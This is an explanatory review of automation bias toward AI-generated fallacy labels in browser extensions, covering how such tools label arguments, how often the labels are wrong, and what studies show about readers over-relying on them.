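# Automation bias toward AI-generated argument labels, and whether hedged interfaces reduce it

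## What argument labels are and what automation bias means

An argument label is a short category, such as "straw man" or "no evidence given", that software attaches to a piece of reasoning. Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over other available information, including one's own correct judgment. Automation bias toward argument labels can arise in ordinary situations. For example, residents of a town are arguing on a forum about a lower speed limit outside a school, and one of them writes, "Think of the parents who will get that phone call." A reader's browser extension highlights the sentence and labels it "appeal to emotion".

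Goffredo, Dore and colleagues (2025), in *DISPUTool 3.0*, define an appeal to emotion as an "unessential loading of emotional language". On that definition, the label means that at this step the resident appeals to feeling where a reason is needed. It doesn't settle whether the speed limit should come down, since the next sentence of the post may give the accident figures. It also doesn't mean the resident is dishonest, because people can appeal to feeling sincerely. A reader who decides that the lower limit is a bad idea because this argument for it is flawed commits the fallacy fallacy. That reader is treating the label as a verdict, a judgment that settles whether the argument is good or its conclusion true.

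The label may also be wrong by its own definition, which depends heavily on the word "unessential". In a dispute about children and cars, parents' grief is arguably part of what the town has to weigh.

### Tools that label arguments

Extensions similar to the one in the example already exist. According to its developer's description on the Chrome Web Store, *Logicat* adds a small button above every post on X and Reddit. Clicking the button sends the post's text to the developer's server, which returns a summary, a guess at the author's intentions, and underlining on any fallacies in the post. The developer recommends the tool as a way to waste less time on "low-quality discussions". Showing a guess at the author's motives beside the fallacy marks makes it rather easy for readers to go from noticing one weak sentence to judging the writer.

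Other extensions show more. For each passage it flags, the Chrome Web Store's *CogBias Detector* gives the exact quotation, the name of the technique, a severity rating, a confidence score and an explanation, according to its developer. Some of these products have very few users. The Chrome Web Store listing for *Fallacy Detector*, which uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to look for 15 types of bias and fallacy in news articles, showed 20. Researchers have also built such extensions. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes one that highlights fallacious text, and *Vigil* (Kang, Noels and De Bie, 2026) presents one that, as the reader scrolls, marks wording likely to trigger cognitive biases. The *Vigil* extension can also have a language model reword the passage, and the reader can undo the change.

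DISPUTool, one of several systems for analysing debates, is built around 44 televised US presidential debates from 1960 to 2020. These are manually annotated for claims, premises, the relations between them and six kinds of fallacy: ad hominem, appeal to authority, appeal to emotion, false cause, slippery slope and slogans. Appeals to emotion make up 1,591 of the 2,744 fallacy annotations, or 58%. Visitors can browse the annotations or paste in a debate text of their own. In pasted text, a trained classifier marks where each fallacy begins and ends and labels its type, and a language model, Llama 3 8B, then writes a "repaired" version of the passage.

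Little can be concluded from such a label alone, as one of the developers' own examples shows. A candidate says that "there's been a lot of very divisive, dark things said about Muslims". The system marks this as an appeal to emotion and suggests the replacement "Numerous statements about Muslims have caused division and concern." Much of the factual claim survives the rewrite, as one would expect if the fault lay in the manner of the argument. But it is debatable whether there was a fault, since "divisive" and "dark" may simply describe what people had said. In the developers' tests, the classifier's macro F1 score was 0.739, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a system's marks that are right with the share of real fallacies it finds, and macro F1 is the average across categories. Readers of the classifier's output will therefore see some wrong marks and some fallacies left unmarked.

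Evidence checkers, unlike argument labels, compare a claim with outside sources and report on its truth. *Verify as You Go* (2026) introduces Aletheia, an extension that combines a language model with document retrieval and explains its result in plain language, with the evidence attached. "False" on a claim and "appeal to emotion" on a sentence may look alike on a screen, but only "false" is about the conclusion. This difference matters when applying findings about one kind of tool to the other, because experiments with evidence checkers are far more common than experiments with argument labels.

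The best source on what the public can install is *The Proactive Gap* (Kronhardt, Lehnert and colleagues, 2025), a scoping review, which maps a field without pooling its results. The researchers searched the Chrome and Firefox stores between May and July 2025, screened 951 records and kept 34 extensions that use large language models to process web pages or text from the user. Most of the 34 did nothing until the user asked, and few placed their output inside the page. The 34 include language-model extensions of all kinds, so fewer must label arguments, and the search predates both Vigil and the December 2025 version of Logicat. Whether an extension waits for a request matters for over-reliance, because someone who has to click for an analysis has already chosen a particular post to doubt. An extension that marks everything unasked also reaches people who had no doubts, and they can take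 the lack of a label on a passage as approval.

### Where the idea of automation bias comes from

The concept of automation bias grew out of aviation research in the 1990s. Working at NASA's Ames Research Center, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) noted in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* that flight computers by then flew the aircraft, detected and diagnosed malfunctions, and recommended decisions. Crews had to decide what to do with the advice.

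*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts the standard illustration of automation bias, an earlier simulator experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. Pilots faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist wrongly instructed them to shut down the engine that was not burning. 75% of these pilots complied, against the evidence of their other instruments, while 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist shut down the wrong engine. Because people also make mistakes without automation, only the excess over that 25% baseline can count as automation's effect.

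In 1998 Mosier and her co-authors defined automation bias as the errors that result when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong cue, as the pilots did, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no cue. Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate omission with a pilot who overlooks a drift in altitude because no alert has sounded, even though the altimeter reading plainly differs from the flight plan. On the forum, a reader makes a commission error by accepting the label "appeal to emotion" on a reasonable sentence, and an omission error by missing a false cause two lines later because the extension didn't mark it. Research on misinformation describes a related phenomenon, the implied truth effect, in which unmarked content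 seems sounder because other content is marked.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges and map were always accurate. The aid gave no announcement for six events, and for six others it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while participants without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Those with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and 23.1% of them followed all six.

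Even so, the aid improved performance overall. The table gives the mean number of correct responses, and its middle row is the last row minus the first.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid worked | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

People gave about eleven more correct responses where the aid worked and about six fewer where it failed. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off or how much it depends on the aid's reliability. If people kept responding at the same rates, the net benefit would vanish once the aid failed on roughly one event in five. Those rates would probably change, since people tend to grow warier of a poor aid, but the calculation gives some idea of how much an argument labeller's error rate matters.

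Findings from a cockpit simulator plausibly carry over to someone reading a post, but the research reviewed here does not establish how strongly. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the field and discusses automation bias together with complacency, the slack monitoring of a system that seems to be working. It found complacency when several tasks compete for attention, which describes Skitka's students, who had to track a moving target with a joystick throughout, better than it describes a forum reader. But a later review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias in single tasks as well, including reading medical scans and heart traces.

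Parasuraman and Manzey also reported that the bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the user's analysis, and when users get no information about how confident the aid is in each case. A bare label such as "appeal to emotion" partly meets both conditions, because it is a finished classification and looks the same whether the model was nearly certain or close to guessing.

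### Failing to look, and looking but deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues count a mistake that follows a wrong cue as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. A pilot who follows a faulty instruction shows the bias if the instruments indicated it was wrong, but not if the pilot had nothing else to go on. This condition is usually easy to meet for argument labels, because the evidence is the text directly under the highlight. A reader using an evidence checker may not have such evidence. If the tool wrongly marks a claim about crime figures as false and the reader cannot check it, the reader has been misled but has not neglected better information.

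Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people follow the cue without consulting the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence and follow the cue anyway. On the forum, a reader with the weak form accepts the label without rereading the sentence. A reader with the strong form rereads the sentence and finds nothing wrong, but concludes that the software must have detected something.

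Each form fits one explanation of the bias. The cognitive-heuristic account holds that people save effort by relying on the cue instead of checking. The overtrust account holds that they credit the system with more ability than it has. Jovchevski and colleagues report mixed evidence from Skitka's group. In a 2000 study, belief in the superior judgment of computers was only weakly related to commission errors. In earlier work, where all the relevant data were easy to access, such beliefs strongly predicted compliance with advice that the data contradicted. A label on a visible sentence more closely resembles the earlier situation, which suggests that deference may matter at least as much as laziness here. The two problems would need different remedies, because a design that gets people to reread the sentence helps those who hadn't looked at it much more than those who looked and still deferred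 to the label.

### Trust, reliance and the two ways of going wrong

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is what a person does with its output. Skitka's participants underrated their aid, estimating on average that about 82% of its directives were correct when the true figure was 94%. They still followed it in nearly two thirds of the cases where their own instruments proved it wrong. Lower trust ratings are therefore not enough to show that an interface changes what users do.

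Over-reliance means following automated advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), called over-reliance "misuse" and used "disuse" for neglecting a system that would have served people better than their own efforts. Later research on algorithm aversion found that people discounted an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperformed human judgment. A reader who rejects every fallacy label will avoid commission errors but also miss the straw man that the software correctly found.

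Readers should have high discrimination, which is the share of right labels they follow minus the share of wrong labels they follow. It is zero for readers who accept every label and for readers who accept none.

Designers have several measures that might raise it. A uniform hedge puts the same tentative wording, such as "this may be an example of", on every label. A varying hedge changes its wording or confidence level with how likely each label is to be right, so its value depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. A disclaimer warns generally that the system can be wrong, sometimes with an accuracy figure, and does not point to any one label. A rationale gives the reason for the label alongside it. Questions ask the reader to examine the passage, as in the extension in *FallacyCheck* (Kronhardt, Zilt and colleagues, 2025). A delay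 holds the label back for a time, and a judge-first design has readers commit to an opinion before they see the label.

Each measure should make people follow wrong labels less often without making them ignore right ones. Suppose readers follow 80% of right labels and 60% of wrong ones. Their discrimination, the gap between the two rates, is 20 percentage points. If a hedge lowers the rates to 60% and 40%, over-reliance falls by a third, but discrimination is still 20 points and readers are no better at telling good labels from bad. A hedge that lowered only the rate for wrong labels, to 40%, would double discrimination to 40 points.

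## How an argument label is produced and how often it is wrong

The harm over-reliance can do depends on how many labels are wrong. Labeling tools typically split the text into passages and send them to a language model with a list of categories. The model returns one category or none for each passage, and the interface marks the result on the page.

*Skeptik* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes the full process a browser extension uses to label fallacies in news articles. The extension collects the article's text from the paragraph tags in the page's code and discards adverts and sidebars. It then prompts the model to identify where any of nine fallacies might occur in the article, giving a definition and an example of each. For each suspected fallacy, the model returns a category, a range of sentence numbers and a reason. The extension underlines those sentences in the category's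 colour and links them to a tag with the fallacy's name.

The extension in *Iffy-Or-Not* uses a shorter list of five fallacies, and its prompt gives the model, Llama-3-8B, definitions and examples of each. The model has to quote the offending words, name the fallacy and explain it, or else return "nothing". The developers started with seven fallacies but dropped hasty generalisation and red herring because the model handled them badly. The extension should therefore never mark a hasty generalisation, however obvious it is. The model also sometimes answered with categories that were not on the list, such as "appeal to tradition".

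### Where the steps go wrong

Some fallacies can't be recognised from the passage alone. Identifying a straw man, for example, requires knowing what the opponent really said. Blodgett, Bonial and colleagues (2025), in *Illuminating Logical Fallacies with the CAMPFIRE Corpus*, dropped the straw man from their list for this reason and kept only a narrower version that needs little outside knowledge. Fan and colleagues list five of their nine fallacies as needing information from outside the article, including cherry picking, since an article doesn't show which data its author left out. A model that receives only the article has to guess the missing information or draw on what it learned in training.

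Giving models more context seems to help. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, added counterarguments, explanations and the arguer's likely goals to the input. Across datasets covering 29 fallacy types, F1 scores for models without task-specific training rose by up to 0.60, though a gain that large was not typical.

Choosing a single category also causes a problem, because different models can choose different categories for the same weak argument. *Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) gives the example of a teaching assistant who proposes a few extra points for students who completed a hard assignment. The professor objects that students will stop working if "we give everyone a perfect score for no reason". The dataset's answer key labels this an "extension fallacy", which means attacking an exaggerated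 version of what someone proposed. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the same label, but GPT-4.1-mini chose hasty generalisation, Llama-3.3-70B chose false cause, and Gemma-3-27B chose deductive fallacy. A reader would have learned something different about the professor's reply from each model.

The researchers also had o4-mini name the five argument patterns that best matched each passage, in order. Its top choice was in the correct category for 66.7% of passages, and at least one of the five was for 88.5%. For about 22% of passages, the model listed a pattern from the correct category but ranked one from a wrong category first. Readers can't see this if the interface shows only the top choice.

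Models also react to words that often accompany fallacies. Singh (2026), in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tested a classifier on a comment that cited "multiple studies" on exercise and heart health and concluded, "therefore I should start going to the gym more often". The classifier marked it as a fallacy. Blodgett and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 tended to label clauses as scapegoating when they contained the word "blame" and as ad hominem when they contained an insult such as "charlatan", though many of these clauses lacked other elements that the fallacy requires.

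The gym comment is a legitimate appeal to authority. *Iffy-Or-Not* defines the fallacy as relying on someone "who is not really an authority on the facts relevant to the argument". Good and bad appeals to authority can use the same words ("experts say", "my doctor told me"). The difference is the source's expertise, which a short comment seldom establishes. Attacks on a source raise the same difficulty. Singh's best classifier still mistook some valid concerns about who funded the research for ad hominem attacks.

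Telling a model to look for fallacies may itself make it find them in sound text. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Socrates or Smartypants*, mixed fallacious Reddit posts with 502 sound sentences from ordinary web text and gave them to nine language models. All nine caught almost every fallacy but also flagged many of the sound sentences. Claude 3.7, for instance, flagged the advice "If you are a beginner, it is best to begin with a flat board" as too general. Models that reason at length before answering were generally better at naming the type of fallacy, but they raised more false alarms than DeepSeek V3 and Grok-2, which answer directly. The researchers suspect that the reasoning models overanalyse and hold sentences to too strict a standard.

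### Why people dispute the correct label

The measured error rate depends on which labels are counted as correct, and Xu and colleagues note that there is no generally accepted classification of fallacies. They use 14 types, Blodgett and colleagues use 25, and LOGIC, a dataset that Jin and colleagues released in 2022, uses 13. LOGIC files slippery slopes under hasty generalisation, so a model that recognises a slippery slope must label it a hasty generalisation to be marked correct.

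People also disagree when they use the same list. Singh had two annotators judge whether arguments were valid or fallacious, and they disagreed about "Think of the poor families being torn apart!" One took it as a legitimate moral appeal and the other as a fallacious appeal to pity. They would probably also disagree about the resident who asked the forum to think of the parents. Another argument the annotators disagreed about was "Sally doesn't believe in God, so she must be an atheist", which is a false dichotomy if one counts agnostics separately and close to a definition otherwise.

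Even labels that developers present as successes can be doubtful. Fan and colleagues show their extension marking a hasty generalisation in an *Economist* article on the Iowa caucuses. The passage they quote mentions that extreme cold can make the caucuses' problems worse and that a blizzard was forecast. They argue that the article overemphasises one factor and neglects what caucuses contribute. But the passage barely generalises, and another reader could reasonably see it as only a remark about the weather.

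Researchers usually measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Singh's annotators gave the same answer on 88.3% of 60 arguments. If each of them called about half the arguments fallacious, they would have agreed on 50% by chance, so kappa would be (0.883 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about .77.

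To raise agreement, Blodgett and colleagues wrote litmus tests for each fallacy in their scheme, which a clause has to pass to receive that label. A slippery slope, for example, needs a starting event and a resulting event. The text has to present both events as intentional, the second as a more extreme version of the first, and the first as an indirect cause of the second. Their example of a passing text is a warning that allowing pet cats will sooner or later lead to someone keeping an alligator. Three annotators with university training in linguistics practised for two weeks and then independently labelled three documents containing 194 clauses and similar units.

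Their overall kappa ranged from .69 to .86 across pairs of annotators, which is high for this task. But it combines two judgments, whether a clause contains a fallacy and which fallacy it is, and most clauses contain none. Kappa was .72 to .89 for the first judgment. It was .47 to .72 for the second, excluding clauses in which both annotators found no fallacy. The lower range matters more for argument labels, because readers see the name of the fallacy. Part of the improvement over earlier schemes may also come from leaving out the fallacies that depend most on outside knowledge. Blodgett and colleagues report that kappa for hasty generalisation was only .38 in a Reddit dataset from 2021.

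A detector's accuracy score therefore measures its agreement with the labels one group chose. Some labels scored as errors are defensible, and readers can reasonably object to some scored as correct.

### How well current models do

For several years, researchers mainly compared fallacy detectors on two collections. LOGIC holds 2,449 short examples, many of them from quiz and study websites. CoCoLoFa, which Yeh and colleagues released in 2024, has 7,706 comments that crowd workers wrote on news stories with help from a language model. Classifiers trained on CoCoLoFa reach F1 scores of about 0.86 on its test set.

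Papadopulos and colleagues report some of the best recent results on LOGIC for models without task-specific training. Given only the names of the 13 categories, six language models chose the right one for 56% to 63% of the examples. The researchers then had a model extract typical patterns for each category from LOGIC's training examples, and added these to the prompt along with similar solved examples. With these additions, o4-mini reached 74.2%. It did much better on fallacies with a recognisable structure, such as circular reasoning, than on red herrings and equivocation, which depend more on meaning and context. *Follow My Lead* (2025) also reports substantial gains for models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from splitting each fallacy's definition into yes-or-no steps.

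The same o4-mini scored up to 84.7% on Reddit comments and 81.7% on passages from US presidential debates. The debate score is less impressive because a program that always answered "emotional language" would score 62.5%, the share of test passages in that category. Neither LOGIC nor the debate set includes sound passages, so scores on them don't measure how often a model flags good arguments. The Reddit set includes a "no fallacy" category.

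Whole documents are harder to label. Blodgett and colleagues gave GPT-4o and o1 their three documents, along with the definitions and the elements each fallacy requires. The models' overall F1 scores were .90 and .89, but these were high because many clauses contained no fallacy. Of the 14 fallacies in the answer key, GPT-4o labelled one correctly and o1 three. The sample is small, but the gap between the two ways of scoring is too wide to be due to chance. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) also found low scores on a broader set of tasks. DeepSeek-R1-32b, given no examples, averaged a macro F1 of 0.29 on five argument-reasoning tasks, three of which involve detecting fallacies.

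Fan and colleagues found no dataset of news articles that marks which sentences contain which fallacy, so they ran their detector on 3,825 articles and compared the results with analysts' ratings of the articles' reliability. Articles rated less reliable had more flags per 1,000 words, but the correlation was modest (−.30). The correlation can't show whether any particular flag is correct, because a detector that only reacted to heated language might produce the same pattern.

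None of these tests includes a model released in 2026, and newer models may well score higher. But greater ability wouldn't settle the disputed cases. Xu and colleagues also found that reasoning models raised more false alarms, which suggests that better reasoning doesn't automatically make a detector more cautious.

The way a developer phrases the request can matter as much as the choice of model. Singh measured how often two Llama models flagged 150 valid arguments, most of them from Reddit, under three prompts:

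| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instruction to answer "valid" or "fallacy" | 9.3% | 18.7% |
| Four solved examples | 20.7% | 34.0% |
| "Does this argument have a logical fallacy?" | 54.0% | 74.0% |

The larger model did worse every time. Singh chose about 60% of the valid arguments because they contained phrases that often accompany fallacies, so false alarms may be rarer on ordinary comments. Still, the plain question in the last row is roughly what a person would type into a chatbot.

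Classifiers with nearly the same benchmark score can differ widely in how often they flag valid arguments. Singh trained one classifier on CoCoLoFa alone. It scored 86.2 on that benchmark and flagged 64% of the 150 valid arguments. Singh trained another on the same data plus 703 pairs of similar sentences that differ only in their logic, such as "He hasn't eaten in 12 hours, so he is probably hungry" and a version that concludes he must be a terrible guitar player. This classifier scored 86.6 on the benchmark but flagged only 26.7% of the valid arguments.

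### What a flag is worth on a real forum

*Iffy-Or-Not* reports a technical test of Llama-3-8B on 630 items: 531 fallacious examples from LOGIC and 99 plain facts from a science website. The model flagged 515 of the fallacious items and 4 of the facts. It gave 438 of the 515 the right category. It got 9% wrong on ad hominem, its best category, and 27% wrong on appeals to popularity, its worst.

Of the model's 519 flags, 438 (84%) had the right category, and the developers show this figure to the extension's users. In 515 cases (99%), the flagged item contained a fallacy of some kind. But 84% of the test items were fallacious, so the model had few chances to flag an item without a fallacy.

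Suppose instead that 10% of the sentences on a forum are fallacious. Out of 1,000 sentences, 100 contain a fallacy and 900 don't. If the model performs as it did in the test, the flags work out as follows:

- Fallacious sentences flagged: 100 × 515/531 ≈ 97
- Sound sentences flagged: 900 × 4/99 ≈ 36
- Share of flags that are right: 97 / (97 + 36) ≈ 73%

More than a quarter of the flags now fall on sound sentences, although the model is no worse than before. The 4% false-alarm rate is also probably too low for a forum, because a heated comment looks much more like a fallacy than a fact about the universe does. If the rate on real comments were 20%, the model would flag 180 of the 900 sound sentences, and only 97 of 277 flags, or 35%, would be right. The 20% is an assumption, but it is close to the rate Singh measured for Llama-3.1-8B, a similar model, with four examples in the prompt.

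These figures count a flag as right if the sentence contains any fallacy at all. If the label also has to name the right one, the shares drop to about 62% and 30%. They depend heavily on how common fallacies are, as the same calculation shows for other forums:

| Share of sentences that are fallacious | Flags that are right, at 4% false alarms | Flags that are right, at 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
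| 5% | 56% | 20% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% |
| 30% | 91% | 68% |

The calculation also assumes that the model still catches 97% of fallacies, which is optimistic for comments messier than quiz examples. If it caught 70%, the 35% share of correct flags would fall to 28%.

Readers cannot judge from benchmark accuracy how far to trust a flag. A model with 84% benchmark accuracy could be right about 90% of its flags on one forum and 20% on another. A confidence score beside each label would help only if it tracked the model's actual errors. A developer could get a more useful figure by having people check a random sample of the tool's flags on the relevant forum, although the checkers would disagree about some of them.

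## How a reader turns a label into a verdict

Suppose the reader on the town forum sees "appeal to emotion" over the sentence about the parents and concludes that the lower speed limit is a bad idea. The highlight draws the reader's eye, and the reader takes the label as a sign that something is wrong with the sentence. The reader then treats a fault in the argument as a fault in the proposal, assumes that the unmarked sentences are sound, and stops checking. A reader can take some of these steps without going on to the rest. Researchers have studied most of the steps with labels on news headlines and images, and much less with labels on arguments.

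### The Iffy-Or-Not user study

The study of the *Iffy-Or-Not* extension did use argument labels. Its 18 participants were aged 18 to 44, mostly had degrees, and came from a Telegram channel and a university mailing list. After a walkthrough of the extension, each participant read one thread with it and one without it. The threads came from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, and their topics included population decline and whether children should have access to the web.

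Participants had 15 minutes per thread to pick the two highlights they found most dubious and write a message about each for future readers. With the extension, they could hover over a highlight to see the fallacy's name and an explanation, follow search queries that the model suggested, and read questions about the passage. The developers interviewed everyone afterwards.

Eighteen interviews can show that a reaction occurs, but not how common it is. If three of 18 people report a mistake, the true rate among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 41%. The developers also didn't plant wrong labels or record whether participants accepted the ones the model happened to produce, so the study can't measure how often participants over-relied on the labels or how well they told correct labels from wrong ones.

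### From a highlight to "something is wrong here"

A label can mislead only readers who notice it, and some labels go largely unnoticed. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* (Betzer, Booth and colleagues, 2025) tested tags like those Twitter used in 2022 to mark state-affiliated accounts. The tags had no measurable effect on belief in false claims, apparently because participants rarely noticed them (Nyhan, 2023, an earlier version of the paper). Fact-check labels reduced belief far more.

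Fallacy highlights colour the words themselves, so they are presumably harder to miss than a tag beside an account name. The *Iffy-Or-Not* participants paid attention to them, but their task required it. It is not yet known how much attention readers pay to such highlights in ordinary browsing.

Participants tended to treat a highlight as marking text that was problematic in general, rather than as marking a particular fallacy. Few opened the explanations. With the extension, they opened 1.39 highlights on average, fewer than the two they had to write about. In the interviews, they said they already knew the fallacies from the walkthrough. But a reader who knows what an appeal to emotion is still doesn't know why the model found one in a particular sentence, or whether it was right. The instructions may also explain part of this behaviour, since asking participants to pick the "most dubious"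 highlights implies that the highlights are dubious.

Anchoring is one psychological explanation for this step. People who see a judgment early tend to stay close to it, even when they then think for themselves. A reader who sees "appeal to emotion" before reading the sentence may start by assuming the sentence is manipulative and then look for what makes it so. One participant seems to have worried about this, and asked for a switch to turn the highlights off because "I don't want to immediately know the fallacies". The study didn't test for anchoring, which would require comparing people who judged the passage before seeing the label with people who judged it after.

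There is better evidence that a short tag can change how good an argument looks. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group was not told who had written the comments, and each of the others saw a single author tag on all 32. The tags were unrelated to the quality of the reasoning, and people had written every comment with AI assistance, whatever its tag.

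The table gives the average ratings on five-point scales.

| Author tag | Logical accuracy of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

Sound comments scored about the same under every tag, 3.84 on average. Fallacious comments scored about 1.4 points lower than sound ones without a tag, but only about half a point lower with the tag "human". Participants were about as confident under the human tags as under the others, so they didn't seem to notice that they were doing worse. Nahar and colleagues also gave the comments to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose ratings barely changed with the tag.

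These tags concern authorship, and no software gave an opinion on the reasoning, so the experiment shows that people are sensitive to tags but not that they defer to an AI judge. One would expect a wrong fallacy label to make a sound passage look worse. None of the tags did this to sound comments, although a reassuring tag made flawed comments look better. However, a fallacy label is a much more direct accusation than "written by AI", so it could well have this effect.

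### From a flawed argument to a false claim

A reader who accepts a fallacy label may reasonably become less confident in the conclusion. Suppose the reader thought there was a 50% chance that a lower speed limit would prevent accidents, and the resident's post raised this to 60%. If the label is right and the post gave no real reason, the reader should go back to 50%. Going down to 40% would be the fallacy fallacy, since a bad argument for a proposal isn't normally evidence against it. But if the road-safety officer who drafted the proposal can offer nothing better than an appeal to parents' feelings, that is some evidence that the accident figures don't support it, and much stronger evidence than the same appeal in a neighbour's forum post.

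To detect the fallacy fallacy, researchers would need to know what people believed before reading the argument, after reading it, and after seeing the label. The *Iffy-Or-Not* developers instead asked participants whether they had ever treated content as false because it contained a fallacy. Three said they had, and one of them said "it's easy to dismiss something as false if it contains a fallacy". Most said they had not, and one described fallacious statements as incomplete and possibly partly true.

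The count of three may be too low, because the extension's description had warned participants about the fallacy fallacy, and people don't always notice or admit a mistake they have just read about. Another participant objected to the highlights because someone giving an opinion on a forum isn't "correct or wrong", which suggests that this person took the highlights as rulings on correctness, although the extension only marks fallacies.

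An earlier study by the same developers suggests that people can notice flaws in arguments without changing their minds. Twelve students each chose the thread they felt most strongly about, read seven comments on it, and then read a short introduction to judging arguments and spotting misuses of persuasion. When they reread the comments, many felt they were being more critical. Only three changed their position on the thread's claim, each by one point on a seven-point scale, and none changed sides. The students saw no labels, and people may give up a claim more easily when they have no strong view on it.

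A study of image labels gives stronger evidence that people judge a claim by a label that doesn't address it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the US and the EU social media posts that each paired a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. A control group saw no labels. Two other groups saw "AI-Generated" labels on images, and some of the labels in one of these groups were wrong.

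The labels described only how an image was made, but participants who saw them were less likely than the control group to believe true claims with AI-generated images. They were also better at rejecting false claims with AI-generated images, with an estimated 84.9% chance of a correct answer, compared with 82.1% without a label. If the labels had simply made people think harder about each post, participants should also have judged the true claims better.

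*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a related effect for text in a probability sample of UK adults, although the label had few wider effects. Earlier experiments gave mixed results, and some found that labelling text as AI-generated did not affect its credibility. The fallacy fallacy may work in the same way. Readers could be more likely to carry a fault over to the claim with argument labels, because a label about reasoning bears more closely on a claim than a label about who or what produced an image. So far, the only direct evidence that readers of argument labels commit the fallacy fallacy is a few people's own reports.

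### What readers make of unmarked text

Warnings on some false headlines can make the remaining headlines look more accurate. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this effect in *The Implied Truth Effect* and argued that it can follow from sound reasoning. A headline without a warning may have passed a check or may never have been checked. Readers who can't tell which should believe it slightly more than they would if no headlines carried warnings.

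The argument uses Bayes' rule, which gives the belief a person should hold after new evidence. Let p be the reader's initial belief that a headline is true, c the chance that someone has checked it, and e the chance that a check gives the wrong result. In a simple version of the model, where only headlines that fail a check get a warning, the belief after seeing no warning should be:

p(1 − ce) / [p(1 − ce) + (1 − p)(1 − c(1 − e))]

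Suppose half of all headlines are true, and 40% of false headlines and 5% of true ones get a warning. A headline without a warning then has about a 61% chance of being true. The absence of a warning should raise a reader's belief whenever false headlines are more likely than true ones to get a warning. If headlines that pass a check also get a tag, a headline with no tag must be unchecked, and the reader's belief should stay at 50%.

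Pennycook and colleagues tested these predictions in two experiments. In one, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Half of them saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered the average rating of the false headlines they appeared on from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without warnings, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These increases are tiny, but about a third as large as the drop for headlines with warnings. Of the participants asked, 21.5% thought the headlines without warnings had passed a check.

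The other experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. The effect was larger:

| False headlines | Share that participants would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| No stamps on any headline | 29.8% |
| Stamped "FALSE" | 16.1% |
| Unstamped, while others carried "FALSE" | 36.2% |

When the researchers also stamped some true headlines "TRUE", the increase for unstamped headlines disappeared and slightly reversed, as the model had predicted.

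Participants who saw only "FALSE" stamps were right to think better of unstamped headlines in general. Each person saw 16 true headlines and 4 false ones without a stamp, so 80% of the unstamped headlines were true, compared with half of all headlines in the control group. The harm was that the four unstamped false headlines benefited too.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. Participants who saw labels were more likely than the control group to believe false claims accompanied by human-made images, most of which carried no label. They were not significantly more likely to believe true claims with such images. Overall, the labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though this effect was only just statistically significant.

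For argument labels, the only evidence that readers take unmarked text as sound is one *Iffy-Or-Not* participant's worry that people would think "just the highlight is the iffy part and everything else is accurate". Another participant complained that the extension had missed some unsubstantiated statements, so at least one reader didn't take unmarked text as sound.

Unmarked text means something slightly different on an argument labeller. An extension that scans the whole page has checked every sentence, but it may have missed some fallacies and never looked for others. Suppose 10% of the sentences on a forum are fallacious, and the model catches 70% of them and flags 4% of the sound sentences. About 3% of the unmarked sentences would then be fallacious. A reader would be right to trust an unmarked sentence a little more, but only to be free of the fallacies on the model's list, since a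 false accident figure would also go unmarked.

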